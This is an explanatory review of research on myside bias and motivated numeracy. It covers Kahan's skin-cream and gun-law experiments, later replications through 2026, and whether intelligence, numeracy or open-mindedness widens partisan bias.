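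Perkins (2019), in *Learning to reason*, describes follow-up experiments that he first reported in 1986. In one, he asked 20 high-school students to write down their thoughts on an issue, with the aim of showing good thinking, not persuading anyone. They gave an average of 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. Students with higher scores on a short IQ test gave more arguments for their own side (a correlation of 0.53) but no more for the other side (−0.18). Twenty students are too few for precise estimates, but Perkins found the same pattern among 99 college and graduate students, with correlations of 0.37 and −0.08. In another group of 36 high-school students, neither correlation was statistically significant, and he could not explain why.

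Whether this makes the intelligent students more biased depends on how one measures bias. Suppose one student gives three arguments for her side and one against, and another gives five for and one against. The second student's list is more lopsided, since 83% of her arguments favour her own side, compared with 75% of the first student's. But she gave just as many opposing arguments as the first student, and differs only in having given more for her own side.

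The students could think of more opposing arguments than they first gave. When an interviewer pressed the 20 high-school students with general questions that gave no hints about the issue, they added an average of 4.9 arguments for the other side and 3.8 for their own. Only three changed their minds. The more intelligent students were less likely to change their position or confidence in it (a correlation of −0.55), and they tended to be more confident afterwards. This result is more worrying than the argument counts, but it comes from the same small group, and the more intelligent students may have had better grounds for their opinions to begin with.

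Perkins published these findings with two colleagues in a book chapter in 1991. Few researchers followed them up for some years.

### Myside bias and intelligence

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak later measured the size of the bias directly. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told one group of Americans that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. They told a second group that the Ford Explorer was equally dangerous and asked whether Germany should ban it. The eightfold figure was true of the Explorer. In the first group, 78% wanted to ban the German car, but only 51% of the second group thought Germany should ban the Explorer. Participants of above-average intelligence showed as large a difference as the rest.

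Toplak and Stanovich had already asked people to write arguments both for and against proposals such as making students pay the full cost of university. Most wrote more arguments for their own side, and the imbalance was unrelated to cognitive ability. This differs from Perkins's result, perhaps because these participants knew they were supposed to cover both sides.

Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues asked people to criticise flawed experiments whose conclusions either supported or contradicted their opinions. People with greater verbal ability wrote better criticisms in both cases. But everyone was harder on the experiments that contradicted their opinions, and how much harder did not depend on verbal ability.

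Stanovich and West also examined 15 beliefs that varied with people's own circumstances. Smokers, for example, were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. None of the 15 differences was smaller among the more able participants. Some of these differences may not have been biases. People who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer, but some of them presumably voted for him because they already thought so.

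Most of this research used university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. This narrower range tends to weaken any correlation between ability and bias. Even so, several of the correlations were zero, which is surprising if intelligence gives much protection against bias.

Intelligence does help when a task tells people to set their beliefs aside. Suppose an experimenter tells people to assume that everything smoked is good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, and then asks whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does, and more intelligent people are better at saying so despite the absurd conclusion. Stanovich and his colleagues attribute the contrast with other tasks to the instructions. In their account, more intelligent people are better at setting a belief aside once they know they have to, but no better at noticing the need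 when nobody mentions it, as is usually the case in everyday life.

These studies therefore support the claim that intelligence does not protect people from myside bias. They give no reason to think that intelligent people have a larger bias than others.

### The bias blind spot

In 2012, West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described common biases to people, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and asked how prone they and others were to each one. Most people thought themselves less prone than others. This blind spot was at least as large in more able people as in everyone else, and slightly larger on some measures of ability and thinking style.

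An able person who says she is less biased than average could be right, so the researchers also tested people for some of the biases they had described. Those with larger blind spots generally did no better on the tests, so their higher opinion of themselves had little to do with their performance.

*The New Yorker* covered the study in an article called "Why smart people are stupid". A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, objected that the magazine had changed the finding. The title of the original paper says only that cognitive sophistication "does not attenuate" the blind spot. According to the paper, the blind spot is an exception, since more able people are less prone to most of the other biases psychologists have studied. The blind spot also concerns people's confidence in their own objectivity, not how biased their judgements are.

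### Polarised opinions

The stronger claim began with surveys of public opinion. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, classifies people by whether they favour hierarchy or equality, and individualism or community. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, found that Americans with opposed values disagreed most about climate change among those who knew the most science and were best with numbers. This group was also not the most concerned about climate change, although many commentators had assumed that people who are unconcerned do not understand the science.

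Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern in the General Social Survey, a representative survey of Americans. They examined six issues and measured education by highest qualification, whether a person had studied science, and score on a test of scientific facts. Political divisions over stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change widened with at least two of these three measures. On evolution, for example, each step from liberal to conservative lowered the odds of accepting the science, and did so by a further 24% among people with more science education.

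Political divisions over genetically modified food and nanotechnology did not widen with education. Both topics were controversial, but neither had become a dispute between liberals and conservatives. Education therefore does not seem to make people more extreme about science in general. The effects that Drummond and Fischhoff did find were also small. For stem cell research, the interactions between education and politics explained about 1% to 2% of the variation in opinion. The climate analysis gave a larger estimate but included only 141 people.

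Surveys of this kind record what people believe but not how they came to believe it, and opinions can diverge with education even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose two people each start out 50% confident of a claim, and one reads only newspapers that support it while the other reads only newspapers that oppose it. Both treat each article as doubling the odds in the direction it favours. After one article each, they are 67% and 33% confident, a gap of 34 points. After four each, they are 94% and 6% confident, a gap of 88 points. If educated people read more, they will disagree more, even though they weigh each article exactly as others do. Their choice of newspapers may be biased, but it need not be more biased than other people's.

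Educated people may also know better what their political side thinks and repeat it in surveys. Or they may describe their politics more accurately. If some less educated respondents call themselves conservative without holding typically conservative views, the average difference between liberals and conservatives will look smaller among the less educated.

Drummond and Fischhoff discuss two other explanations, that educated people are better at motivated reasoning and that they are overconfident. Earlier surveys had found similar polarisation among people who thought they knew a lot about science, and how much people think they know can have little to do with how much they actually know. Confidence alone might therefore make opinions more extreme.

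To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to give people the same evidence and see how they use it. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2013 experiment in which Kahan did this. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to accept or reject evidence according to whether it suited their politics. The evidence contained no numbers, but its political implications were easy to miss on a casual reading. A person who doesn't notice that evidence threatens her side cannot be biased against it, so reflective people may only have been better at recognising unwelcome evidence, and no more willing than others to dismiss it.

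### The skin-cream experiment

The experiment on numeracy avoided this problem because participants had to read a table and choose between two conclusions, one of which was correct. Kahan and his colleagues ran it in the spring of 2013 with 1,111 American adults and circulated the results that September. Participants first took a nine-question numeracy test, on which the average score was 3.7. Each person then saw one of four versions of the task.

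In one version, medical researchers have developed a cream for skin rashes. Because rashes sometimes improve or get worse on their own, the researchers give the cream to some patients and not to others, and count the results after two weeks.

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse | Share who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

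Participants saw the four counts but not the percentages in the last column. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't.

The correct method is to compare rates of improvement, which shows that patients did better without the cream. Of the 298 users, 223 improved (74.8%), compared with 107 of the 128 non-users (83.6%). A reader who looks quickly may conclude that the cream works, because far more users improved than got worse (223 against 75) and more users than non-users improved (223 against 107). But the first comparison ignores the patients without the cream, and the second ignores the fact that there were more than twice as many users.

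Kahan and his colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Yu and Opfer (2024) point out in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* that someone who compares the raw counts will do worse than someone who ignores the numbers and guesses. Across all versions of the problem, 59% of participants answered incorrectly.

A second version used the same numbers but reversed the headings, so that 223 users got worse and 75 improved. The easy answer was now that the cream did harm, and the correct answer was that it helped.

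The other two versions were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows stood for cities with and without a ban, and the columns for cities where crime had risen or fallen. In the third version, crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 of the cities without a ban and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 74.8% of the cities with a ban and 83.6% of those without. The cities with a ban did better, even though the raw counts suggest that the ban increased crime. The fourth version again swapped the headings, which reversed the correct answer.

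Kahan and his colleagues expected people to read the data in a way that protected their standing with others who shared their politics, and they expected numerate people to be better at this. Numerate liberals and conservatives would then disagree about the table. If political disagreement about evidence came from poor understanding instead, numerate people would be more accurate whatever the table showed, and numerate liberals and conservatives would mostly agree about it.

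More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem whichever answer was right, and politics made no meaningful difference. Three quarters of those in the top tenth for numeracy solved it correctly, but only 57% of the top tenth solved the gun law problem.

To see where numeracy had helped, the researchers used a statistical model to compare people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered three correctly. The table gives the more numerate group's advantage on the gun-law problem in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error in brackets. The data are congenial to liberals if, correctly read, they show that the ban reduced crime, and to conservatives if they show that it increased crime.

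| | Congenial data | Uncongenial data |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped people reach the right answer when they would like it, but had little or no detectable effect when they would not. The gap in correct answers between the two cases was therefore larger among the more numerate (45 percentage points) than among the less numerate (25 points). The surveys could not establish that more able people were more biased when everyone had seen the same data. Kahan and his colleagues called this pattern motivated numeracy.

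The additional 20 points have a margin of error of 16, however, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Later attempts to repeat the finding, including Yu and Opfer's, have had mixed results. The numerate participants were still more accurate overall, like the able readers in the invented example earlier.

### Selective effort

Kahan and his colleagues proposed that numerate people do the harder calculation only when the easy answer is unwelcome. For example, a numerate liberal might see the table in which crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban, which at first seems to show that the ban increased crime. Because she dislikes that answer, she checks it, notices that the two groups of cities differ in size, and works out the rates. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban than of those without one. A numerate conservative who sees the same table likes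 the easy answer and doesn't check it. If the headings are reversed, the conservative dislikes the easy answer and works out the rates.

A less numerate liberal may be just as unhappy with her first impression, but she is less likely to find what is wrong with it. On this account, ability gives people a better method, which they use when it might help their side and neglect when the evidence already seems to favour their side. It does not create or strengthen the wish to reach a particular answer.

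The less numerate participants' mistakes also count against a simpler explanation, that people ignored the table and gave their party's view. If they had, the less numerate would have been as accurate as the more numerate when the data supported their party's view, because repeating that view requires no arithmetic.

But the researchers inferred this uneven effort from people's answers. A numerate conservative who said that the ban increased crime may have stopped at the raw counts, or he may have worked out the rates, disliked the result and found a reason to discount it. The second is much closer to post-hoc rationalisation than the first, which is an honest mistake made by not checking. The experiment cannot distinguish between them because nobody had to explain their answer.

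Uneven checking also does not require a political motive. The correct answer did not depend on anyone's beliefs about guns, but someone with good reason to expect a ban to reduce crime also had good reason, like the reader of the ice cream study, to look twice at a table that seemed to show the opposite. One unexpected result suggests that this happened. A participant of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to read the gun data correctly when they showed that the ban had increased crime than when they showed that it had reduced crime. Kahan and his colleagues suggested that many people across the political spectrum expected the ban to fail. If so, a table that seemed to show that the ban had worked surprised those people, and they checked it for that reason, whether or not they disliked the result.

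Kahan and colleagues nevertheless argued that reading evidence this way is rational for the individual. One citizen's opinion on gun control or climate change has almost no effect on policy, but holding the wrong opinion can lose her the trust of her friends and colleagues. The best reasoners should therefore do it most. But a society whose members all protect their standing this way will be slow to agree on the facts. Kahan and colleagues argued that better scientific education would not solve the problem, and recommended trying to keep factual questions from becoming markers of political identity.

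This explains why someone might want to agree with her own side, but less numerate people have the same reason to and can do it without arithmetic. Kahan and his colleagues accepted that even people with modest reasoning skills can easily learn what their group believes, but thought that greater skill adds the ability to find evidence for it. They limited their argument to the few factual questions that have come to mark political loyalty. On questions that don't divide Americans along political lines, such as whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, they expected the most able people to make the best use of the evidence.

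## New tests of whether ability increases bias, 2017 to 2026

The claim that ability increases bias depended heavily on a gun-law experiment by Kahan and colleagues. In that experiment, the congeniality gap was 20 points wider among more numerate people, with a margin of error of 16 points. Many researchers have tried to repeat the result since 2017. Most have found that people read data more accurately when the answer suits them, but few have found that numeracy widens the gap.

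### The first failed replication

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, gave 76 Brown University students a series of problems about data. Some concerned political issues, such as gun control and affirmative action, and others were neutral. Numerate students did better overall, and students did better when the correct answer agreed with their views. But among students who only read the data and answered, the advantage from agreement was nearly the same at both levels of numeracy, at 25 points for the more numerate half and 26 points for the less numerate half.

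Other students, chosen at random, first had to pick the best interpretation of the data from a list that included the correct method, comparing rates, as well as the tempting shortcuts. In this group the gap shrank to 3 points among the more numerate, whose accuracy rose from 43% to 68%. The gap also shrank among the less numerate, to 11 points, but their accuracy fell from 28% to 13%, which left little room for a gap.

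Ballarini and Sloman inferred that numerate people can recognise the right method when they see it beside the wrong ones, even if it leads to an unwelcome answer. On this view, a preference biases people by stopping them from noticing that their first answer needs checking. However, about a third of the numerate students who saw the list suspected that the study was about bias, which may have made some of them more careful.

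Kahan objected to the words "failed to replicate". *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, reprints an email in which he told Ballarini and Sloman that their sample was much smaller than his and had a different spread of numeracy and political views. He and Ellen Peters, a co-author of the original study, made the same argument in *Rumors of the “Non-Replication” of the “Motivated Numeracy Effect” are Greatly Exaggerated*, which also reports their own successful replication.

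The psychologist Mark Brandt agreed with them in a guest post on Kahan's website. Only about 5% of the students leaned Republican, and few students at a selective university are very bad with numbers, so the study provided little evidence about conservatives or people who are. Brandt also pointed out that each student had answered several problems, whereas Kahan's participants had each seen one.

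A rough calculation supports the complaint about size. To find out whether numeracy widens the gap, researchers compare four sets of answers: those of more and less numerate people, each on congenial and uncongenial data. If about half the answers are correct and each set contains n of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is about

1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1.96 / √n

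Ballarini and Sloman analysed 206 answers from 55 students, after excluding 21 others who had not seen every kind of problem. Even if none of those answers had concerned neutral topics, each set would have contained about 51, which gives a margin of 27 points. The study could therefore easily have missed a difference of 20 points, as they acknowledged in their discussion.

### Mixed results from larger samples

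By 2020, successful replications of the original finding seemed to outnumber failed ones. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) listed four successful replications. Kahan and Peters had repeated the experiment with 1,596 people. Washburn and Skitka had tested 1,347 people on several issues, including health care and nuclear power. Khanna and Sood had run three studies on gun laws, and Nurse and Grant had tested 504 Australians on climate change.

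This list is less impressive than it looks, because researchers have used "motivated numeracy" for two different results. One is that people interpret data more accurately when the data support their views, and the other is that this gap in accuracy is larger among numerate people. Connor and his colleagues say they reproduced the "motivated numeracy effect", although the gap in their experiment was no larger among numerate people.

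The 746 participants, most of them British, read either a table about a skin cream or one about a strict new entry policy and radicalisation among immigrants. People with egalitarian values were less likely to read the policy table correctly when it showed that the policy had reduced radicalisation. Numeracy did not significantly change this pattern with either of two measures of political values (P = 0.72 and P = 0.87, where a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant).

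The study had its own weaknesses. The researchers had planned to recruit 1,600 people but could not afford to. They also asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the topic beforehand, hoping this would reduce bias, but had no comparison group that skipped the research. Their numeracy test had only seven questions, and people answered 5.4 correctly on average, so it can't have distinguished well between good and very good reasoners.

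Emil Persson and colleagues in Sweden then published *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Preregistering a study means publishing the plan before collecting data, so that researchers cannot choose whichever analysis gives the result they want. Specialists have described the outcome differently. Three of Persson's team later worked on a COVID-19 study that cites a preregistered replication as having failed to find the pattern, while a 2023 review classed Persson's results as mixed.

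For *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues had 1,500 Americans read tables about lockdowns, face masks, the side effects of a vaccine, or hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had endorsed as a treatment. They ran the study in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, and expected Democrats and Republicans to misread the tables in opposite directions. They found no significant difference between the parties on any table, and no sign that numerate people were more partisan.

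This result is surprising, given how bitterly Americans were arguing about those topics. One possible reason is that the researchers had dropped 681 people, almost a third of those recruited, for failing attention checks, and so kept the more careful readers. Because there was no partisan gap to begin with, the study is also a poor test of whether numeracy widens one.

### Prior beliefs as a rival explanation

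Even when more numerate partisans disagree more about what a table shows, party loyalty may not be the cause. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, argued that most experiments had not separated the effect of people's political identity from the effect of what they already believed about the facts. Democrats, for example, are more likely than Republicans to think gun control reduces crime. If able people rely more than others on what they already believe, they will seem more partisan even if they don't care which party is right.

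Suppose, to take invented figures, that 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans believe that a ban on guns reduces crime. Less numerate people are 5 points more likely to read a table correctly when it agrees with their own belief, and more numerate people are 25 points more likely. A table that supports the Democrats' side agrees with the beliefs of 80% of Democrats, and a table that contradicts it agrees with the beliefs of 20%. The congeniality gap among Democrats is then

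less numerate: (0.8 − 0.2) × 5 = 3 points

more numerate: (0.8 − 0.2) × 25 = 15 points

The figures for Republicans are the same. A researcher who recorded only each person's party would conclude that numeracy made people five times as partisan, even though party loyalty affected no one.

In three studies, Tappin and his colleagues measured people's factual beliefs as well as their politics, and estimated the influence of each while holding the other constant. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but no more among sophisticated reasoners than among others. Prior beliefs affected sophisticated reasoners more, fairly consistently across the studies. Able people may therefore diverge more, as the earlier experiments concluded, but because of their prior beliefs rather than their political identity.

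The difference matters because, as with the ice cream study, someone who doubts a table because of what she already knows isn't necessarily rationalising. But people may have taken their factual beliefs from their party, so statistical controls can't fully separate the effects of those beliefs from the effects of party loyalty.

Maguire and colleagues found an especially clear effect of prior belief. One table compared how often COVID-19 and influenza patients had a dry cough. The researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer. Yet 86% of people said that the table linked a dry cough to COVID-19, as they had presumably heard in the news. The political parties did not disagree about this question, so nobody had an obvious political reason to want that answer. Expectation alone can therefore produce large errors on this task.

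### A representative sample of Americans

The strongest test of the original claim came from Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. Among earlier attempts to replicate it, they counted one success by an independent team (Nurse and Grant, in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and Peters could still argue that the failures came from small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and his colleagues set out to rule out that explanation.

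The researchers recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel whose organisers draw members from a list designed to cover the whole American population. This gave them a probability sample, whereas people in the usual online sample find the survey themselves and tend to be more educated and more liberal than average. The sample was also about twice the size of Kahan's. Before starting, they confirmed with a researcher from the original study that the panel was representative enough to meet the earlier criticism. They also preregistered their own study.

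In January 2022, each participant gave an opinion on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. After answering nine numeracy questions, participants read about a study comparing cities that had adopted a policy on that topic with cities that had not. A table showed the results, using the same four numbers Kahan had used. Participants then said whether the policy had increased or decreased an outcome such as gun deaths. The researchers randomly varied which answer was correct.

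People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their political side (95% interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate people were also more accurate, and numeracy helped about equally with congenial and uncongenial data. The coefficient relating numeracy to accuracy was 0.111 for congenial data and 0.110 for uncongenial data. The interaction between numeracy and congeniality, which measures whether the gap in accuracy widens as numeracy rises, was 0.002 (P = 0.94). If motivated numeracy were correct, numeracy should have helped mainly with congenial data, as it did in Kahan's experiment.

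The high P value is unlikely to be due to too small a sample, because the sample was large enough to detect a 9-point gap easily. By the rough formula above, 2,355 answers divided into four equal sets give a margin of about 8 points on the difference between two gaps, compared with 27 points for Ballarini and Sloman. The study would very likely have detected a widening as large as the 20 points in Kahan's experiment.

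The sample was also more varied than the Brown students. The interaction was close to zero among both liberal Democrats (0.006) and conservative Republicans (−0.001), so combining the parties did not mask an effect in just one of them.

On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, numeracy seemed if anything to narrow the gap. People below the median for numeracy were 19 points more likely to be right when the data suited them, while people above it were only 2 points more likely. But this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.089). Only about a fifth of participants had the gun-control problem, so the margin of error was roughly 18 points, no better than in Kahan's experiment. Taxation was the only topic where the pattern resembled Kahan's, and that too could have been due to chance (P = 0.069). The evidence against a general effect is therefore much stronger than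 the evidence about any single topic.

Stagnaro and colleagues also checked whether prior beliefs explained the congeniality gap. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the table agreed with what they already believed. After allowing for this, they were still 8 points more likely to be right when the result suited their political side. Numeracy did not strengthen the influence of prior beliefs either (P = 0.80), contrary to Tappin and Rand's earlier findings with Pennycook. Prior belief remains a good explanation for part of the gap, but it is less certain that able people rely on it more.

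### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If numerate people are not using their skill selectively, something else must produce the gap. To investigate what, McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, examined people's reasons as well as their answers. Across three studies, 2,799 participants interpreted data on the effects of gun-control measures. In the first two studies, they reached the correct conclusion more often when it matched their political preferences. Numeracy and effort each made correct reasoning more likely, but neither was related to the size of this bias.

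Kahan argues that people who dislike the easy answer look harder and find the correct method. McKenna and Dunning found instead that people whose data supported their views more often reached the right conclusion without a valid statistical argument for it.

The numbers in Kahan's table show how this can happen. In one version, the handgun ban had reduced crime but looked harmful at first, because crime had risen in far more cities with a ban than without. But a supporter of the ban could notice instead that crime fell in 75 cities with a ban and only 21 without, and conclude that the ban worked, which is correct. Her argument is invalid because there were more than twice as many cities with a ban, but she can get the right answer without noticing this or calculating a rate.

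This explains how bias can be unrelated to skill. Kahan and his colleagues had designed the table so that two common shortcuts led to the wrong answer, and they took a correct answer as a sign that someone had done the harder calculation. But other shortcuts lead to the right answer, and anyone who wants that answer can find one. Numerate people may have a better argument available, but a poor one is enough to satisfy them and less numerate people alike.

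McKenna and Dunning tested two versions of the idea that these people had simply guessed in favour of their own side and invented an argument only because the researchers asked for one. In their second study, forced guessing did not account for the pattern. In the third, people's rationales, valid or not, had some influence on how they dealt with several further scenarios. If people had merely been announcing their party's view, the particular argument they gave should not have affected how they dealt with those scenarios.

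McKenna and Dunning call this "expressive rationalization". It is closer to post-hoc rationalisation than anything in Kahan's data, because the experiment recorded people's justifications and showed that they accepted poor ones more readily when they liked the conclusion. Many of these people would not have accepted the same argument if it had supported the other side, which is the criterion in Schwitzgebel and Ellis's Test B. But the results don't fully separate wanting a conclusion from already believing it. A person who honestly expects gun control to work may also be too easily satisfied by an argument that it does. Statistical training did not reduce the bias.

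### Effort and cognitive reflection

The preprint *When Beliefs Collide with Evidence* describes three experiments that measured how hard participants were thinking, which Kahan had not done. In two of them, with 505 and 767 participants, the researchers used response time as the measure of effort. In the third, with 113 participants, they measured responses of the heart and blood vessels, which react to mental effort.

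People were more accurate when the data agreed with their beliefs, and numerate people were more accurate than others. But the researchers found no evidence that anyone worked harder on unwelcome data, or that beliefs affected accuracy more among numerate people. Numerate people put in more effort than others whether or not they liked the answer.

In the last experiment, however, more effort clearly went with more correct answers only among participants who had received instructions on how to solve the problem. Without the right method, people could evidently think for a long time and still be wrong. The instructions raised accuracy overall but did not reduce the advantage people had when the data suited their views.

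These results count against selective effort, although response time is a crude measure of it, since a person may spend thirty seconds either testing an answer or finding an excuse for it. Taber and Lodge's students did spend longer on arguments they disagreed with, but they were reading paragraphs from campaign groups, which give people more to argue with than a table of four numbers does.

Other researchers have tested cognitive reflection instead of numeracy. In a preregistered study, *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,963 ratings of news messages from 504 people in the United Kingdom. Participants favoured messages that suited their views on both political and non-political topics. If reflective people use that ability to defend their side, the more reflective participants should have shown more of this bias.

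Borghi and his colleagues concluded that any relationship between reflection and bias was probably small. On political topics, reflection was more likely to be associated with less bias than with more. Their results for inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, were inconclusive. The findings contradict the prediction that reflection makes political bias worse, but they also suggest that reflection is unlikely to remove it.

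*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* distinguished two kinds of bias. More numerate people had less absolute bias, meaning their judgements were more accurate overall. But numeracy did not change how strongly people's attitudes skewed their judgements in one direction.

### Explaining flawed evidence to others

In all these experiments, people judged evidence they were given. Able people might show more bias when they present evidence to others, because they have more choice about what to say. Only someone who notices that a study is badly designed can choose to point out the flaw when the study supports her opponents and keep quiet about it when the study supports her.

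*Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability* (2026), in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied*, reports two preregistered experiments on whether ability increases bias. The researchers measured how well people could evaluate the quality of scientific evidence, then had them communicate about flawed evidence on polarised topics. The evidence agreed with some participants' beliefs and contradicted others'.

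Able participants' messages were biased towards what they already believed, but no more than those of less able participants. Their messages were also generally more accurate and more open about the evidence. These experiments add to the research on tables by examining the arguments people make, not just the answers they choose. Perkins had found in the 1980s that intelligent students produced more arguments for their own side but no more for the other. In the newer experiments, people who were better at judging evidence seem to have used that skill on their own side's evidence as well as the other side's. But the participants were describing a particular piece of evidence, and the result might be different in a debate they wanted to win.

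### Topics on which education increased bias

The best recent evidence that ability can sometimes increase bias comes from Cefala, Kartal and colleagues' *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (2026). They surveyed 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom, and paid them for correct answers to a 16-question news quiz. Most of the questions were about immigration, climate change, inequality or science. The science category also included public health and controversial or conspiratorial claims.

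The researchers asked British participants, for instance, whether the latest census had put the Muslim share of the population above 20%. The correct answer was no, which suited people who favoured immigration but not people who opposed it. The researchers chose the questions so that the correct answers suited each side equally often on every topic, and they inferred people's views from a separate opinion survey. They measured ability with a 12-question test of abstract reasoning and also by level of education.

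People answered about 40% of the questions correctly when the correct answer was uncongenial, and 18 percentage points more when it was congenial. People who scored higher on the reasoning test did better on both kinds of question, but the gap between the two was almost the same. More educated people also did better on both, and their gap was slightly narrower, though the narrowing was only borderline statistically significant.

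The results differed by topic. On science, each step up a five-level scale of education widened the gap by 4.1 points, or about 16 points between the lowest and highest levels. On immigration, each step narrowed it by 4.5 points. Both estimates are about three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers tested two measures of ability on four topics. Higher scores on the reasoning test did not significantly widen the gap on science, but they narrowed it on inequality.

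| | Change in gap per level of education | Change in gap per point on the reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +4.1* | +0.7 |
| Climate change | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| Immigration | −4.5* | +0.4 |
| Inequality | −0.3 | −1.4* |

*Changes are in percentage points. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.*

Cefala and his colleagues found that abler people also tended to hold stronger views on science. To explain why education increased bias about science but reduced it about immigration, they suggest that attitudes to science have become part of abler people's identity. If so, education may widen the gap by giving people a side to defend rather than by making them better at defending it. The researchers add that able people may be better at recalling evidence for what they want to believe, but they could not test this with the quiz.

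The study's abstract also describes a "hard–easy pattern", in which more complex topics produce more bias. The evidence is mainly a comparison between the 18-point gap in this study and a gap of about 2 points in an easier American news quiz by Angelucci and Prat, and the two quizzes differed in many other ways. The pattern concerns the overall size of the gap and does not show that ability increases bias more on hard questions than on easy ones.

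After the quiz, participants answered the same questions again with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. When the hint contradicted their first answer, they changed it in 31% of cases, although they had been right only about half the time. They were 3.6 percentage points more likely to change when the hint favoured their side. On science questions, this preference grew by 1.5 percentage points with each additional point on the reasoning test. That result is closer to Kahan's claim, because everyone had the same kind of new evidence and higher scorers used it less even-handedly. But a second analysis, which calculated the preference separately for each person, could use fewer than a quarter of the participants and fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.056).

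A news quiz also differs from a table of data because the answer isn't on the page, so someone who doesn't know a census figure has to estimate it from her other beliefs. Part of the 18-point gap must come from honest but mistaken expectations, and Cefala and colleagues show that their mathematical model makes the same predictions whether people prefer one answer or merely expect it. Their results are a good reason not to conclude that ability never increases bias, but they don't show that it generally does, because education reduced bias on one topic about as much as it increased it on another.

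### Open-mindedness as a kind of rationality

Numeracy and reasoning tests measure how well a person can think when she tries. Many people, though, think of a highly rational person as someone willing to change her mind. Psychologists call this disposition actively open-minded thinking. Someone who has it looks for evidence against her own beliefs, tolerates uncertainty and revises her opinions when the evidence changes. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements about how people should think.

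*Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 682 American adults by Stanovich and Toplak, who had earlier found that intelligence gave little protection against myside bias. People who scored high on open-mindedness were better at telling real conspiracies from false ones, and less likely to endorse political violence or believe in the paranormal. They were also more likely to reject exaggerated claims that the researchers had written to appeal to liberals, such as that prestigious universities conspire to keep out minority students.

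That last result is the most relevant to bias, because open-minded people were somewhat more liberal than others (a correlation of about 0.35). If they had judged the claims by their politics, they should have been more inclined to accept them. But the survey had no matching set of claims that would appeal to conservatives, and it did not measure how the same person treats evidence for and against their views. It also relied on people's descriptions of their own thinking, and someone blind to her own bias may sincerely call herself open-minded. Stanovich and Toplak have not yet tested how much of the benefit reflects higher intelligence.

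Surveys of opinion are less encouraging. *A Note on the Perverse Effects of Actively Open-minded Thinking*, from Kahan's research project, reports that Americans who score higher on open-mindedness are more divided by politics over whether humans are causing climate change. This resembles the earlier finding about science literacy and, like that finding, may not show bias, since open-minded people may simply read more. *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing*, from the same project, reports that people curious about science engage more openly with information that goes against their politics. Curiosity may therefore matter more than skill at calculation, though neither paper compares the two dispositions directly.

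### The results compared

The studies below gave people different tasks, so the sizes of their gaps are not directly comparable. "Present" means that the researchers found a gap but that no single figure in percentage points is available.

| Study | Sample | Measure of ability | Congeniality gap | Did ability widen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Numeracy | 25 points (less numerate), 45 points (more numerate) | Yes |
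| Ballarini and Sloman | 76 American students, 55 in the main analysis | Numeracy, including cognitive reflection | 26 points (less numerate), 25 points (more numerate) | No, but the sample was too small to tell |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 people | Numeracy | Present | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians | Numeracy | Present | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British | Numeracy, including cognitive reflection | Present | No |
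| Tappin and colleagues | Three studies | Cognitive sophistication | Present | Not for political identity, but yes for prior beliefs |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 Americans | Numeracy, including cognitive reflection | None found | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans, probability sample | Numeracy | 9.3 points | No |
| McKenna and Dunning | 2,799 people in three studies | Numeracy | Present | No |
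| *When Beliefs Collide with Evidence* | 505, 113 and 767 people | Numeracy | Present | No |
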